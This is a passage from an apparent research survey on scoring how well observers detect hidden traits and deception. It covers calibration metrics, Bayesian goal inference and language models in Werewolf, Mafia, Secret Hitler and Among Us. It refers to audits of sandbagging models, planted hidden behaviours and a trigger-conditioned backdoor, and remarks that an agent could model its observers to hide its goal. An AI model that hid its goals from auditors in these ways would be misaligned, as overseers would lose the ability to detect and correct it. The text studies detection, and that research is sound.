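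The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An observer who gives a probability of zero to something true gets an infinite penalty, and one such answer makes the observer's average infinite too. Testers who use the logarithmic score therefore often limit how extreme the probabilities can be.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that observers do best on average by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the observer states p, the expected penalty is

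q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term disappears when p = q. The second is uncertainty that the observer can do nothing about.

A Brier score needs a baseline, just as accuracy does. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf study, the players' suspicions had Brier scores of 0.26–0.29, slightly worse than that baseline, although their AUROC of 0.55–0.58 was slightly better than chance. The suspicions contained a little information about who was deceptive, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

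If the trait is rare, the baseline is much lower than 0.25, because always stating the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b). *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models on a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. When the main model captured a piece, its stated probabilities that the piece was the royal one had a Brier score of 0.14. This is better than 0.25 but much worse than the 0.02 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces.

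### The best that any observer could do

An observer can score low because it reasons poorly or because the evidence is weak. To separate the two, testers can calculate what an ideal Bayesian observer would conclude. This imaginary observer knows the rules, the odds and how each type of agent tends to behave, and it reasons without error from what it sees. No real observer with the same evidence can do better on average.

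The game of Avalon is a convenient example. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) trained a program to play the five-player version, in which three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other. Small teams go on missions, and each member secretly plays a success or a fail card. Good players must play success, while evil players may play either. Everyone then learns how many fail cards were played, but not who played them.

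Consider an ordinary good player who has no special information about the other four, A, B, C and D. There are six possible evil pairs, and each of the four players is in three of them, so each is 50% likely to be evil. A and B now go on a mission, which returns one fail card. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each pair:

P(pair | one fail) = P(one fail | pair) · P(pair) / P(one fail).

If evil players always play fail, exactly one of A and B is evil. The observer can therefore rule out AB and CD as the evil pair, which leaves AC, AD, BC and BD. Each player appears in two of these four pairs, so each is still 50% likely to be evil.

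Suppose instead that each evil player independently plays fail 80% of the time. If only one of A and B is evil, the chance of a single fail card is 0.8. If both are evil, exactly one of them must play fail, so the chance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If neither is evil, it is zero. The likelihoods for all the pairs add up to 4 × 0.8 + 0.32 = 3.52, so the probability of the pair AB is 0.32/3.52, or 9%, and that of each of the four mixed pairs is 23%. The probability of being evil rises to about 55% each for A and B and falls to about 45% each for C and D.

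Evil partners might also coordinate so that exactly one of them plays fail, which makes AB as likely as each mixed pair. The table compares the three assumptions.

| How evil players behave | A or B is evil (each) | C or D is evil (each) | The pair is AB | Each mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play fail | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Play fail 80% of the time | 55% | 45% | 9% | 23% |
| Coordinate on one fail | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

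In the 80% case, A and B are the two most suspicious individuals, but AB is the least likely of the five remaining pairs. An observer who accuses them both is certain to catch at least one culprit but has only a 9% chance of naming the exact pair. Accusing A and C raises the chance of naming the exact pair to 23% but lowers the chance of catching at least one culprit to 77%. Testers therefore have to decide which result counts as correct, and an observer who aims for the other one can lose points.

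The example also shows how much the evidence can limit accuracy. An observer who names one culprit can't be right more than 55% of the time, so 53% would be close to the best possible. The ideal observer's expected Brier score for A is 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. An observer who gives A a 90% chance of being evil has an expected score of 0.37. The excess over 0.248 comes from the observer's overconfidence, and the rest comes from the limits of the evidence.

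Calculating a ceiling requires knowing how the agents behave, as the table shows. Joshi could investigate the ceiling because the opponent in the chess variant was a fixed program whose rules anyone could read. Once the rules stopped giving away the answer, even a purpose-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state didn't reliably beat an even spread of probability. This largely excuses the models' failure to find the royal piece, but not their confidence. With almost no evidence, they should have spread their probability almost evenly, yet the main model was right in only 1 of the 62 captures it made with a stated confidence above 50%.

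Nobody knows exactly how human players or language models behave, so any ceiling on an observer's score is an estimate that depends on an assumed model of the agents. Testers can still compare observers who receive the same evidence. If one scores much higher than another, the evidence was good enough to allow at least the higher score.

### What small samples allow

Training a model to have a hidden trait takes effort, so audits often involve very few such models. Suppose an observer judges five models, with a 50% chance of getting each one right by guessing. Guessing alone would get all five right about 3% of the time (1 in 32) and at most one right about 19% of the time (6 in 32). Five correct verdicts are therefore fairly good evidence of skill, while only one is weak evidence that the observer does worse than chance.

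In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors had to find which of five models were hiding their abilities. In the second phase, the team classified two of the five correctly, which Taylor and colleagues describe as worse than chance. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, but it would give two or fewer half the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

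Coin flips may also be the wrong baseline. If the auditors knew that exactly two of the five models had the trait, there would be only ten possible answers, and a random guess among them would get all five verdicts right one time in ten.

A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain a measured rate is. He and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed rate p̂ in n cases, its limits are

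[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five correct out of five gives an interval from 57% to 100%, and one out of five gives 4% to 62%. He and colleagues credit a model with a reliable advantage only when the whole interval lies above the chance level. They point out that failing this test doesn't show that a model is guessing, since it may only mean that there were too few games.

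Larger samples can reveal smaller advantages over chance. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 60 of 100 verdicts right about 3% of the time, so 60 out of 100 is about as convincing as five out of five. But this holds only if the cases are independent. Kao and colleagues obtained 111 transcripts from only 35 model-played games by cutting each game off at the end of successive days. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator agent 16 times on each AuditBench model with each set of tools. The repeats give a more precise success rate for each model, but they can't show how well the investigator would do on a new kind of behaviour.

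Repeating a question shows how stable an observer's answers are. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) privately questioned models during games of Mafia, then asked the same questions again from the same saved point. Of 90 pairs of answers that should have matched, 42 disagreed, so a single answer from such an observer is a noisy measurement of what it would usually say.

Very low false-positive rates take the most data to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless agents, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 3,000 harmless agents with no false alarms to support a claimed rate of 0.1%.

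### Several guesses and model graders

In AuditBench, an investigator describes the hidden behaviour in its own words instead of choosing from a list. This is closer to a real audit but makes the chance level hard to calculate. Sheshadri and colleagues count the audit as a success if another model matches at least one of the investigator's ten guesses to the planted behaviour.

Ten guesses can raise the score a lot. If each has an independent probability g of being right by luck, at least one of k guesses is right with probability

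1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

With g = 5% and k = 10, this is 40%. Real guesses are not independent, and an investigator might do better or worse than this. Some guesses, such as "it flatters the user", fit many models, and an investigator loses nothing by including them. Testers could estimate the effect of luck by grading each list of guesses against the behaviour of a *different* model. They could also ask for the guesses in order of confidence and report how often the first one is right.

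A lenient grader adds to the problem. If it judged ten wrong guesses separately and mistakenly accepted 2% of such guesses, it would pass 18% of failed audits. Vague guesses are the most likely to be wrongly accepted. Whether "gives biased political advice" matches a hidden loyalty to one country, for example, depends on the grader's instructions.

People can check a sample of the grader's decisions. He and colleagues did this for a model that labelled promises and calls to vote in two of their games. They checked 40 labels that a simpler rule-based program had missed, and confirmed 34 of them. A check of an audit should include rejected guesses as well as accepted ones, because checking only accepted guesses would miss correct guesses that the grader rejected.

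It also matters whether the grader scores the investigator's conclusion or its evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues separately measured how often their tools produced strong evidence, using a grader that already knew the hidden behaviour. This grader had an easier task than the investigator, which has to think of the right hypothesis first. An evidence score therefore measures what an observer could have found, and a conclusion score is needed to measure what it did find. In one case, the evidence clearly showed a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators mistook this for flattery.

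### Manipulability

An observer may do well against an agent that makes no effort to hide and badly against one that does. *Manipulability* is the fall in an observer's score when the agent tries to mislead it:

M = S(agent not trying to mislead) − S(agent trying to mislead).

S is any score for which higher is better. For a Brier or logarithmic score, the subtraction is reversed. The trait, the observer, its access and the chance level should be the same in both conditions, so that only the agent's effort to mislead differs.

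Comparisons between different groups of agents are harder to interpret. Kao and colleagues treat lower detector accuracy as a sign that players deceive better, and their detector did worse on games played by models than on games played by people. But the models' messages averaged 110 words and the people's averaged 6, which may partly explain the lower score.

Testers should report both scores as well as M. On a two-way choice, a fall from 90% to 60% is larger than a fall from 60% to 50%, but the second leaves the observer unable to tell the agents apart any better than by guessing. An observer can also fall below chance, to 20% for example, when the agent makes it believe the opposite of the truth.

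Accuracy can't always separate an observer that is unsure from one that is wrong. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, measures deception in Secret Hitler, where a secret fascist minority works against a liberal majority. After each round, the other players privately say what role they think a player has. For a fascist or Hitler, the deception score is the average of these values:

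- 1 if the answer is "liberal" or "unknown"
- 0.5 if the answer confuses an ordinary fascist with Hitler
- 0 if the answer is the true role

A fascist whom everybody trusts therefore gets the same perfect score as one about whom nobody has an opinion. The difference matters because an unsure player may vote cautiously or ask more questions, while one who trusts the fascist may help to elect Hitler. Leaving out the "unknown" answers, as Karpov and colleagues reasonably do when they measure calibration, would let an observer look good by answering only the easiest questions. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and "unknown" answers separately avoids both problems.

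Probabilities make the distinction even clearer. In a variant of the earlier Avalon mission, A and C are the evil pair, and A plays success to avoid suspicion, so there are no fail cards. An observer who ignores the result still gives A a 50% chance of being evil, for a Brier penalty of 0.25. One who assumes that evil players fail missions 80% of the time lowers that chance to 24%, for a penalty of 0.58. One who assumes that they always fail missions is certain that A is good, for a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

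If 80% is the true rate, the second observer reasoned correctly and was unlucky to meet an evil player who held back. If evil players now hold back more often, the observer's assumption is out of date and A can exploit it. If all evil players always play success, the cards contain no information, and even an ideal observer who knows this is left with the original 50%. An observer can therefore be manipulable partly because the agent has removed evidence and partly because the observer makes mistakes. Only the removed evidence lowers the ideal observer's score.

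*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) examines how a single accusation in Werewolf changes what villagers believe, using 1,224 messages from 200 games. Villagers should become more suspicious when someone makes a well-founded accusation, so a change of belief alone doesn't show manipulation. To measure manipulation, testers have to check whether the message moved the observer's probability estimate away from the truth.

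## Inferring goals from actions alone

When an observer can see what an agent does but not what it says, the standard way to infer its goal is *inverse planning*. The observer considers how an agent with each possible goal would act, calculates how likely the observed actions would be in each case, and uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for each goal.

### Inverse planning step by step

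The observer first needs a model of how goals lead to actions. Assuming that the agent always takes the best action is risky, because a single slip would then rule out its real goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) both assume instead that better actions are more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β·Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′, g)).

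This is the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in situation s. Q measures how good the action is for that goal, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. On a grid where every step costs one point, Q is minus the number of steps the agent needs to reach g if it starts with a. The *rationality parameter*, β, describes how reliably the agent picks good actions. The agent moves at random when β = 0 and almost never makes a mistake when β is very high.

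The observer then multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the likelihood of every action so far:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · P(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid five squares wide and three high. A star is in the top left corner and a triangle is in the top right, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be the goal. The agent first moves up, which brings it one step closer to both, so the observer's probability that the star is the goal stays at 50%.

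Next the agent moves left. A path that starts with this move takes three steps to the star but five to the triangle, so Q is −3 for the star and −5 for the triangle. With β = 1, an agent heading for the star would move left 44% of the time, and one heading for the triangle would do so 6% of the time. The move therefore raises the probability that the star is its goal to 88%, and a second move left raises it to 98%. The table shows how much these conclusions depend on β.

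| β | Star, after moving up | Star, after one move left | Star, after two moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

If the agent first moves left and then back to the right, the two moves cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. An observer who assumed perfect play could not explain this path, because neither goal fits both moves.

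The formula allows for occasional slips but not for bad planning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that the formula assumes the agent has worked out the value of every situation in advance and errs only in single actions. But an agent that looks just a few steps ahead may walk a long way into a dead end. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled agents that make partial plans and revise them as they go. Their program inferred goals accurately even from paths that failed or doubled back, and did better than methods based on the simpler formula.

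An agent may also be wrong about its surroundings. It might move left because it wants the triangle and believes the triangle is on the left. The model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore infers the agent's goal and beliefs together. Inferring both is more realistic, but it gives the observer more explanations to choose from.

### Why several goals can fit the same behaviour

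*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an agent's actions, instead of choosing among a short list of goals. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, so it can represent trade-offs, such as how long a detour an agent would make to avoid harming someone.

Inferring goals from actions alone is difficult because infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

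The noisy model of choice rules out that case but leaves many others. Let V(s) be the value to the agent of being in situation s, and let γ be its *discount factor*, which is how much a reward keeps of its value when it comes one step later. If each action leads to a known next situation s′, the reward must satisfy

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′).

With enough observations, the observer can measure P(a | s), the agent's probability of choosing each action. But nobody can observe V, and every possible V gives a reward function that fits perfectly. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 might lose 9 points for entering a certain square, gain 1 for each step it stays there and gain 10 for leaving. The discounted gains exactly cancel the 9-point loss, so this agent behaves just like one whose rewards don't depend on the square.

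Seeing an agent in new situations can help an observer infer its goals, but more observations of the same kind do not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the case where the observer watches several agents that share a reward. The 2016 paper finds that an observer who can choose any environments needs only a few to remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing the agent in limited situations.

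In the grid, an agent that always goes to the star may want the star, dislike the triangle or prefer the left side. Swapping the two shapes would reveal a preference for the left. Removing the triangle would separate the other two explanations, because an agent that only wanted to avoid the triangle would then have no reason to go to the star.

Conditional traits are harder to detect. The model mentioned earlier that gives wrong answers only to users named Alice may act like any other model until someone named Alice uses it. An observer who can't set up that situation has to wait for it, however good their reasoning is.

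### Recovering motives and strategies from simple games

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) applied inverse planning to social motives. In its games, a chooser picks one of two ways to pay itself and another player, who has no say. The chooser's utility has one weight for its own payoff and another for the other player's. An observer starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it after every choice, using the same kind of formula as above.

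In a test of the model, 83 people watched four programmed characters and predicted their choices. The next table shows whether each character takes option A, given how much A's payoff exceeds B's.

| A's advantage to the chooser, and to the other player | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive | Masochistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| +2, +4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| +2, −4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
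| −2, +4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Taking A in the first row rules out only the masochist, who prefers to lose. A character that takes A in both the second and third rows must be the selfish one. Inferring a character's goals therefore depends as much on which games it plays as on how many.

In simulations with 945 pairs of artificial choosers and observers, the correlation between the chooser's real altruism and the observer's estimate reached 0.89 after 24 rounds. It was 0.93–0.95 in the last rounds for the most consistent choosers and 0.80–0.84 for the most erratic.

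The model also predicted the participants' answers much better than versions that ignored either earlier beliefs or new evidence. It predicted them better than more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few types, which suggests that people judge motives by degree. These comparisons measure how closely the model matches people's answers, not how often those answers were right. The characters always acted consistently with their motives and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

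A different approach is to train a classifier on games played by known strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this for four strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one

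The best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was about 94% accurate with 5% random errors in the moves. Random guessing would be 25% accurate if the strategies were equally common.

Even a perfect classifier could not separate some of these records. If both players cooperate throughout, three of the four strategies produce the same moves. An opponent could tell them apart by defecting once and then cooperating again. In the round after the defection, the unconditional cooperator still cooperates while the other two defect. One round later, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, but win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting because its last defection scored well.

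Huynh and colleagues then used the classifier on games played by language models and reported, for example, that GPT-4o mostly used win-stay, lose-shift (34%) and unconditional cooperation (26%). The 94% accuracy does not apply here, because nobody knows the models' true strategies, which may not be any of the four. The researchers kept only classifications with over 90% confidence, but a classifier can assign high confidence to the best-fitting strategy even when none of the four is right. They also counted every other strategy that fitted a record, so one cooperative game could count towards three strategies. The percentages describe which strategies the play resembled, and are weak evidence of what the models would do against a different opponent.

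### How well people name an agent's goal

People are poor at inferring goals from actions, even in simple grids. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed 300 online workers paths of four to eight moves by two players on an eight-by-eight grid. Each player had two possible goals, and the workers earned a small bonus for each goal they named correctly. When the AI agents had not been trained to make their goals clear, the workers were right about 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a simpler six-by-six grid with one player, another 200 workers were right 59% of the time.

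Yu and colleagues also trained agents to be readable by giving them extra reward when a model of human observers could infer their goals from their moves. Workers who watched these agents were clearly more accurate, and most accurate when the observer model used data on how people move. Because the researchers assigned workers to agents at random, the improvement must have come from the agents' paths. The low scores with ordinary agents were therefore partly due to weak evidence, like the first move up in the example above. An agent could use a similar model of its observers to hide its goal.

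The workers also often disagreed with the standard Bayesian model, which expects agents to take the shortest path. In the simpler grid, the model agreed with the workers only 50% of the time. A version that expected agents to move as people do agreed with them 58% of the time. This may be because people often don't take the shortest path themselves. In the larger grid, the shortest-path assumption predicted only 45% of people's moves, while a neural network trained on other people's moves predicted 79%.

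People who describe an agent's goal in their own words may add goals the agent doesn't have. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people watching a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Observers inferred that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Avoiding holes helps the program reach the exit, so what they saw fits both a goal of reaching it safely and a goal of just reaching it. The two goals would predict different behavior if a dangerous shortcut offered a higher reward. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is.

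### A blind test with known profiles

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) split into two teams to test inference from results alone. Team A invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on tasks involving object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Team B had to recover each agent's profile from those results. The profiles consisted mostly of abilities rather than dispositions, but the test had the same structure as one for hidden dispositions.

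Team B compared agents' performance on tasks with different demands. If an agent fails to find a hidden reward but does well on other tasks that need navigation and memory, it likely lacks object permanence. The team's statistical model applied this reasoning to seven abilities at once, and led to a correct description of about 75% of the agents. It was very good at finding the single weakness of otherwise competent agents.

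Team B's model failed on agents that Team A called "fraudsters". These agents used tricks that looked like object permanence, such as going to where the reward had last been visible. The model had no variable for such tricks, so it wrongly inferred that the agents had object permanence. It made a similar mistake with an agent that understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. Because the model did not include task type, it inferred that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms, which happened to appear in the other tasks.

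On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in Team B's model. An observer using Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the explanations they have thought of. If all of these are wrong, more data may just make the observer more confident in the one that fits best.

### Language models as observers of matrix games

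In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 predicted another player's next move in games with small payoff tables, both as a participant and as an onlooker. It also played better when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had models watch 200-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and name both players' strategies from a list of 19. Guessing at random would get both right about 0.3% of the time. The figures below are the percentage of rounds in which a model named both correctly.

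| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Two players mixing moves in fixed proportions | 41.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A mixed player against one that reacts to its opponent | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The models usually counted how often each player had used each move. Counting works for players that choose moves in fixed proportions, but when a player reacts to its opponent, its rule shows in the order of the moves. The rounds within a match are not independent evidence. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

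Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used algorithms as opponents but told the human participants that their opponent was a real person. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. When the researchers asked models playing the employee to predict the employer's choice, GPT-4.1 did better than chance, DeepSeek's model did no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance. But having to predict first raised the earnings of all three. Gemini's average payoff per round rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though most of its predictions were wrong. As in the chess game with an oracle, success in play is a poor substitute for directly measuring what the observer has inferred.

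Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, studied players with human motives, such as greed and risk aversion. One of their games comes from research on how people predict other people. According to Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*, the game varies the payoffs for two of its four outcomes, so players face four kinds of dilemma, including the prisoner's dilemma. This helps observers distinguish motives that would lead to the same choice in any one dilemma.

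The best language models predicted the players' choices almost as accurately as people did, but they did not improve over the rounds. Unlike people, they failed to recognise a player's motive and apply it to the same player in a new game. The models probably relied on general expectations about how people choose rather than learning about the particular player. Such expectations would be less useful for detecting an unusual trait planted in an AI agent, because the observer has to notice how that agent differs from others.

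## Models as observers in hidden-role games

The language models in those matrix games could judge players only by their moves. Hidden-role games add conversation, in which some players have a reason to lie. Each player is randomly dealt a secret role. The players in the minority usually know each other, while those in the majority know only their own roles and have to work out whom to trust. Because the roles are dealt, experimenters have a ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The best-known games differ mainly in the evidence they provide besides conversation.

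| Game | Secret minority | What everyone learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf or Mafia | Killers who choose a victim each night | Who voted for whom, and who died | Who chose the victim |
| Avalon or The Resistance | Evil players or spies who can sabotage missions | Proposed teams, votes and the result of each mission | Who sabotaged it |
| Secret Hitler | Fascists, one of whom is Hitler | Votes on each government, and the policy it enacts | The cards that the government discarded |
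| Among Us | Impostors who kill crewmates | Reported bodies, and whom the group ejects | What happened in other rooms |

### Votes as a measure of detection

He and colleagues had ten models play one another in SocialGym, which includes six hidden-role games. One model controlled every player on a team, and each pair of models played each game six times, with each model taking each side three times. In their version of Werewolf, two werewolves face four villagers, one of whom, the Seer, can secretly learn other players' roles. The table gives the percentage of villagers' votes that named a living werewolf, for six of the ten models.

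| Model | All votes | Random voting | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 39 | 73 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 41 | 72 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 | 40 | 59 | 74 |
| Gemma3-12B | 59 | 40 | 55 | 62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 36 | 42 | 42 | 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 43 | 20 | 5 |

He and colleagues attribute the better models' improvement on day 2 to the accumulated inspections and votes. Selection probably contributes too. If the villagers vote out one of their own on day 1 and lose another that night, two werewolves face two villagers and the game ends, so the games that reach a second day are mostly ones in which the village avoided that mistake. The lowest scores also need to be read with care, because a model that loses track of who is alive can score below chance without being deceived. Votes for dead players count as wrong, while the random baseline chooses only among the living. The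 day 2 figures for the last two models are based on only 25 and 19 votes.

Players may also vote for someone they do not suspect, so votes are an imperfect measure of belief. In a later experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote itself a strategy guide that recommended "probe votes", cast to see who would defend the target. Villagers who followed the guide put 48% of their votes on a werewolf, down from 68%. They may have become worse at identifying werewolves, or they may have voted for players they did not suspect.

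Results in the other games varied widely. In Undercover, where a minority of players unknowingly describe a different secret word from the majority's, GPT-5-mini named a hidden opponent in 99% of its votes, compared with 33–44% for random voting. In Spyfall, where one player doesn't know the location that the others are discussing, it scored 60%, compared with 36–39% for random voting. In The Resistance, 57% of the teams it proposed contained no spy, compared with about 21% of random teams. Qwen3-32B approved 97% of teams with a spy and 99% of teams without one in that game, so its votes barely distinguished between them. Only GPT-4o had a reliable advantage over chance in all six games.

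Insider, another of the six games, shows that ranking observers by their scores can be misleading. Players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them, the Insider, already knows, and then vote on who the Insider is. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, voted correctly 75% of the time, while GPT-5-mini did so 27% of the time, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-1.7B had better evidence because its questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to name the word alone, which revealed the role. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so the correct guess did not indicate who had known it.

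### How much the talk contributes

He and colleagues also replayed 270 games of Werewolf without any discussion, using the same models and deals. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. The werewolves won 73% of these games, up from 56%.

Without discussion, the models also lose a chance to reason in writing before the vote, so He and colleagues ran a third version in which each model wrote its reasoning privately. The werewolves still won 69% of games, which shows that the villagers had benefited from what the other players said. Much of that benefit probably came from the Seer, who can report inspection results only by talking. If so, the villagers' success depended heavily on believing a true report, and their scores are weaker evidence of how well they could recognise a lie.

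Observers who explain their suspicions in front of a suspect may also reveal information the suspect needs. In Chameleon, everyone except one player, the Chameleon, knows a secret word, and each player gives a clue that should show knowledge of the word without revealing it. GPT-4o players never gave the word itself as a clue, but they named it in 96% of games when discussing whose clues seemed suspicious. A caught Chameleon can still guess the word, and did so correctly 63% of the time when someone had named it, compared with 15% otherwise.

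### Role guesses and expert votes in Secret Hitler

Bauer asked models directly for their beliefs, which avoids the problem with votes. Five-player Secret Hitler has three liberals, one fascist and Hitler. Each round, a president draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to a chancellor, who enacts one of them. Sometimes all three cards are fascist, so a fascist policy does not prove that the president or chancellor is a fascist. After every round, a model playing a liberal privately stated each other player's role. It could answer "unknown", but that counted as wrong.

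R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, did best with 44.3% correct. Qwen 3 32B got 41.4%, and the three other models got between 14% and 36%. Bauer compares these figures with 37.5%, the expected score for assigning roles at random. A liberal who calls every other player a liberal would do better than any of the models, scoring 50%, because two of the other four players are liberals. But this strategy never identifies the fascist or Hitler, whereas R1 Distill identified the fascist 61% of the time and Hitler 36% of the time. Averaged over the three roles, R1 Distill's accuracy was 46%, compared with 33% for calling everyone a liberal. The model had learned something about the other players, but overall accuracy doesn't show this because half of the correct answers are "liberal".

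The conversation in these games may have contained few clues, because the other four players were programs that chose their actions based on a record of what each player had done, while a language model wrote their messages.

In Bauer's comparison with human experts, models took over a decisive late round from competitive games between people, and Bauer measured how often they voted as the expert had. A program that followed a popular strategy guide matched the expert in up to 86.7% of votes. Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper's abstract calls Llama 3.1, matched 59.7%, and a random player matched 53.8%. The program needs no skill at detection to do this, because its liberals always vote yes and its fascists, who know each other's roles, vote no unless one of their own is in the proposed government. Agreement with experts therefore does not measure how well a player has worked out the roles, and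 Llama's low score shows only that it voted differently from them.

### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people, and name the two mafia members in each. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the GPT-4o games and 59% of the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people do.

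The table gives the results by day, with the number of transcripts in brackets. Kao and colleagues used a chance level of about 38–40% for every day. But the mafia never kill their own members, so anyone who dies at night must be innocent. The last column therefore gives the score for guessing at random among the remaining players in a ten-player game.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Guessing among players not killed at night |
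|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) | 52% |

The overall gap of six percentage points is weak evidence of any difference, because it is smaller than its standard error even if transcripts of the same game on different days count as independent. On day 4 the detector did better on the model games, but there were very few of them.

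Even a solid gap would have other explanations, including the length of the models' messages, which gave the detector almost seventy times as much text to read per game. Kao and colleagues argue that length cannot have overwhelmed the detector, because accuracy rose as the transcripts got longer. But later days in the game also bring new votes and deaths, which could raise accuracy even if the extra text made detection harder.

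The bystanders also differed between the two sets of games. The detector often relied on whom the other players accused. If GPT-4o's bystanders were worse than human bystanders at accusing the right people, or talked more like its mafia members, the detector would do worse even if GPT-4o's mafia members deceived no better than human ones. A fairer comparison would keep the bystanders the same and change only who plays the mafia.

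### Vague talk in Among Us

Detection from talk may be hard partly because models playing deceptive roles seldom make claims that anyone could check. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2. They used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive remarks into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (being vague in a misleading way, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened"). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the remarks, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

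An observer who only checked facts would therefore have caught very little. But vagueness may not be a useful warning sign either. Milkowski and Weninger's categories do not include an honest one, and equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had nothing to hide, so some of the labelled deception may just be Llama 3.2's usual way of talking. Concealment is also hard to recognise from a remark alone, because the grader has to know what the speaker left out.

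The mix of types of deception was not reliably related to who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. However, every ejection follows a meeting, so games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings and more remarks of every kind. Measuring equivocation per remark would better test whether suspicion makes impostors more evasive.

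### Whether good detectors are also good deceivers

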